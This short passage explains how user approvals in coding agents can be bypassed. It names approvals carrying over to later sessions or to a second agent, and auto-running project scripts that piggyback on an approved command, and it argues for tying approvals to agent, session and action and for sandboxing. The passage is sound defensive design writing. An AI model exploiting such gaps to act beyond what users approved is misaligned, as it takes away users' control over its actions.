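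Approval also fails if the agent then does something other than what the user approved. *Approval Laundering* (2026) describes several ways this happens in coding agents, such as when an approval carries over to a later session or to a second agent. The software should tie each approval to one agent, session and exact action, and ask the user again if any of them changes. This doesn't catch side effects, such as a script in the project's files that runs automatically with an approved command, because the command itself hasn't changed. Only a sandbox or a similar restriction can limit what the script does.
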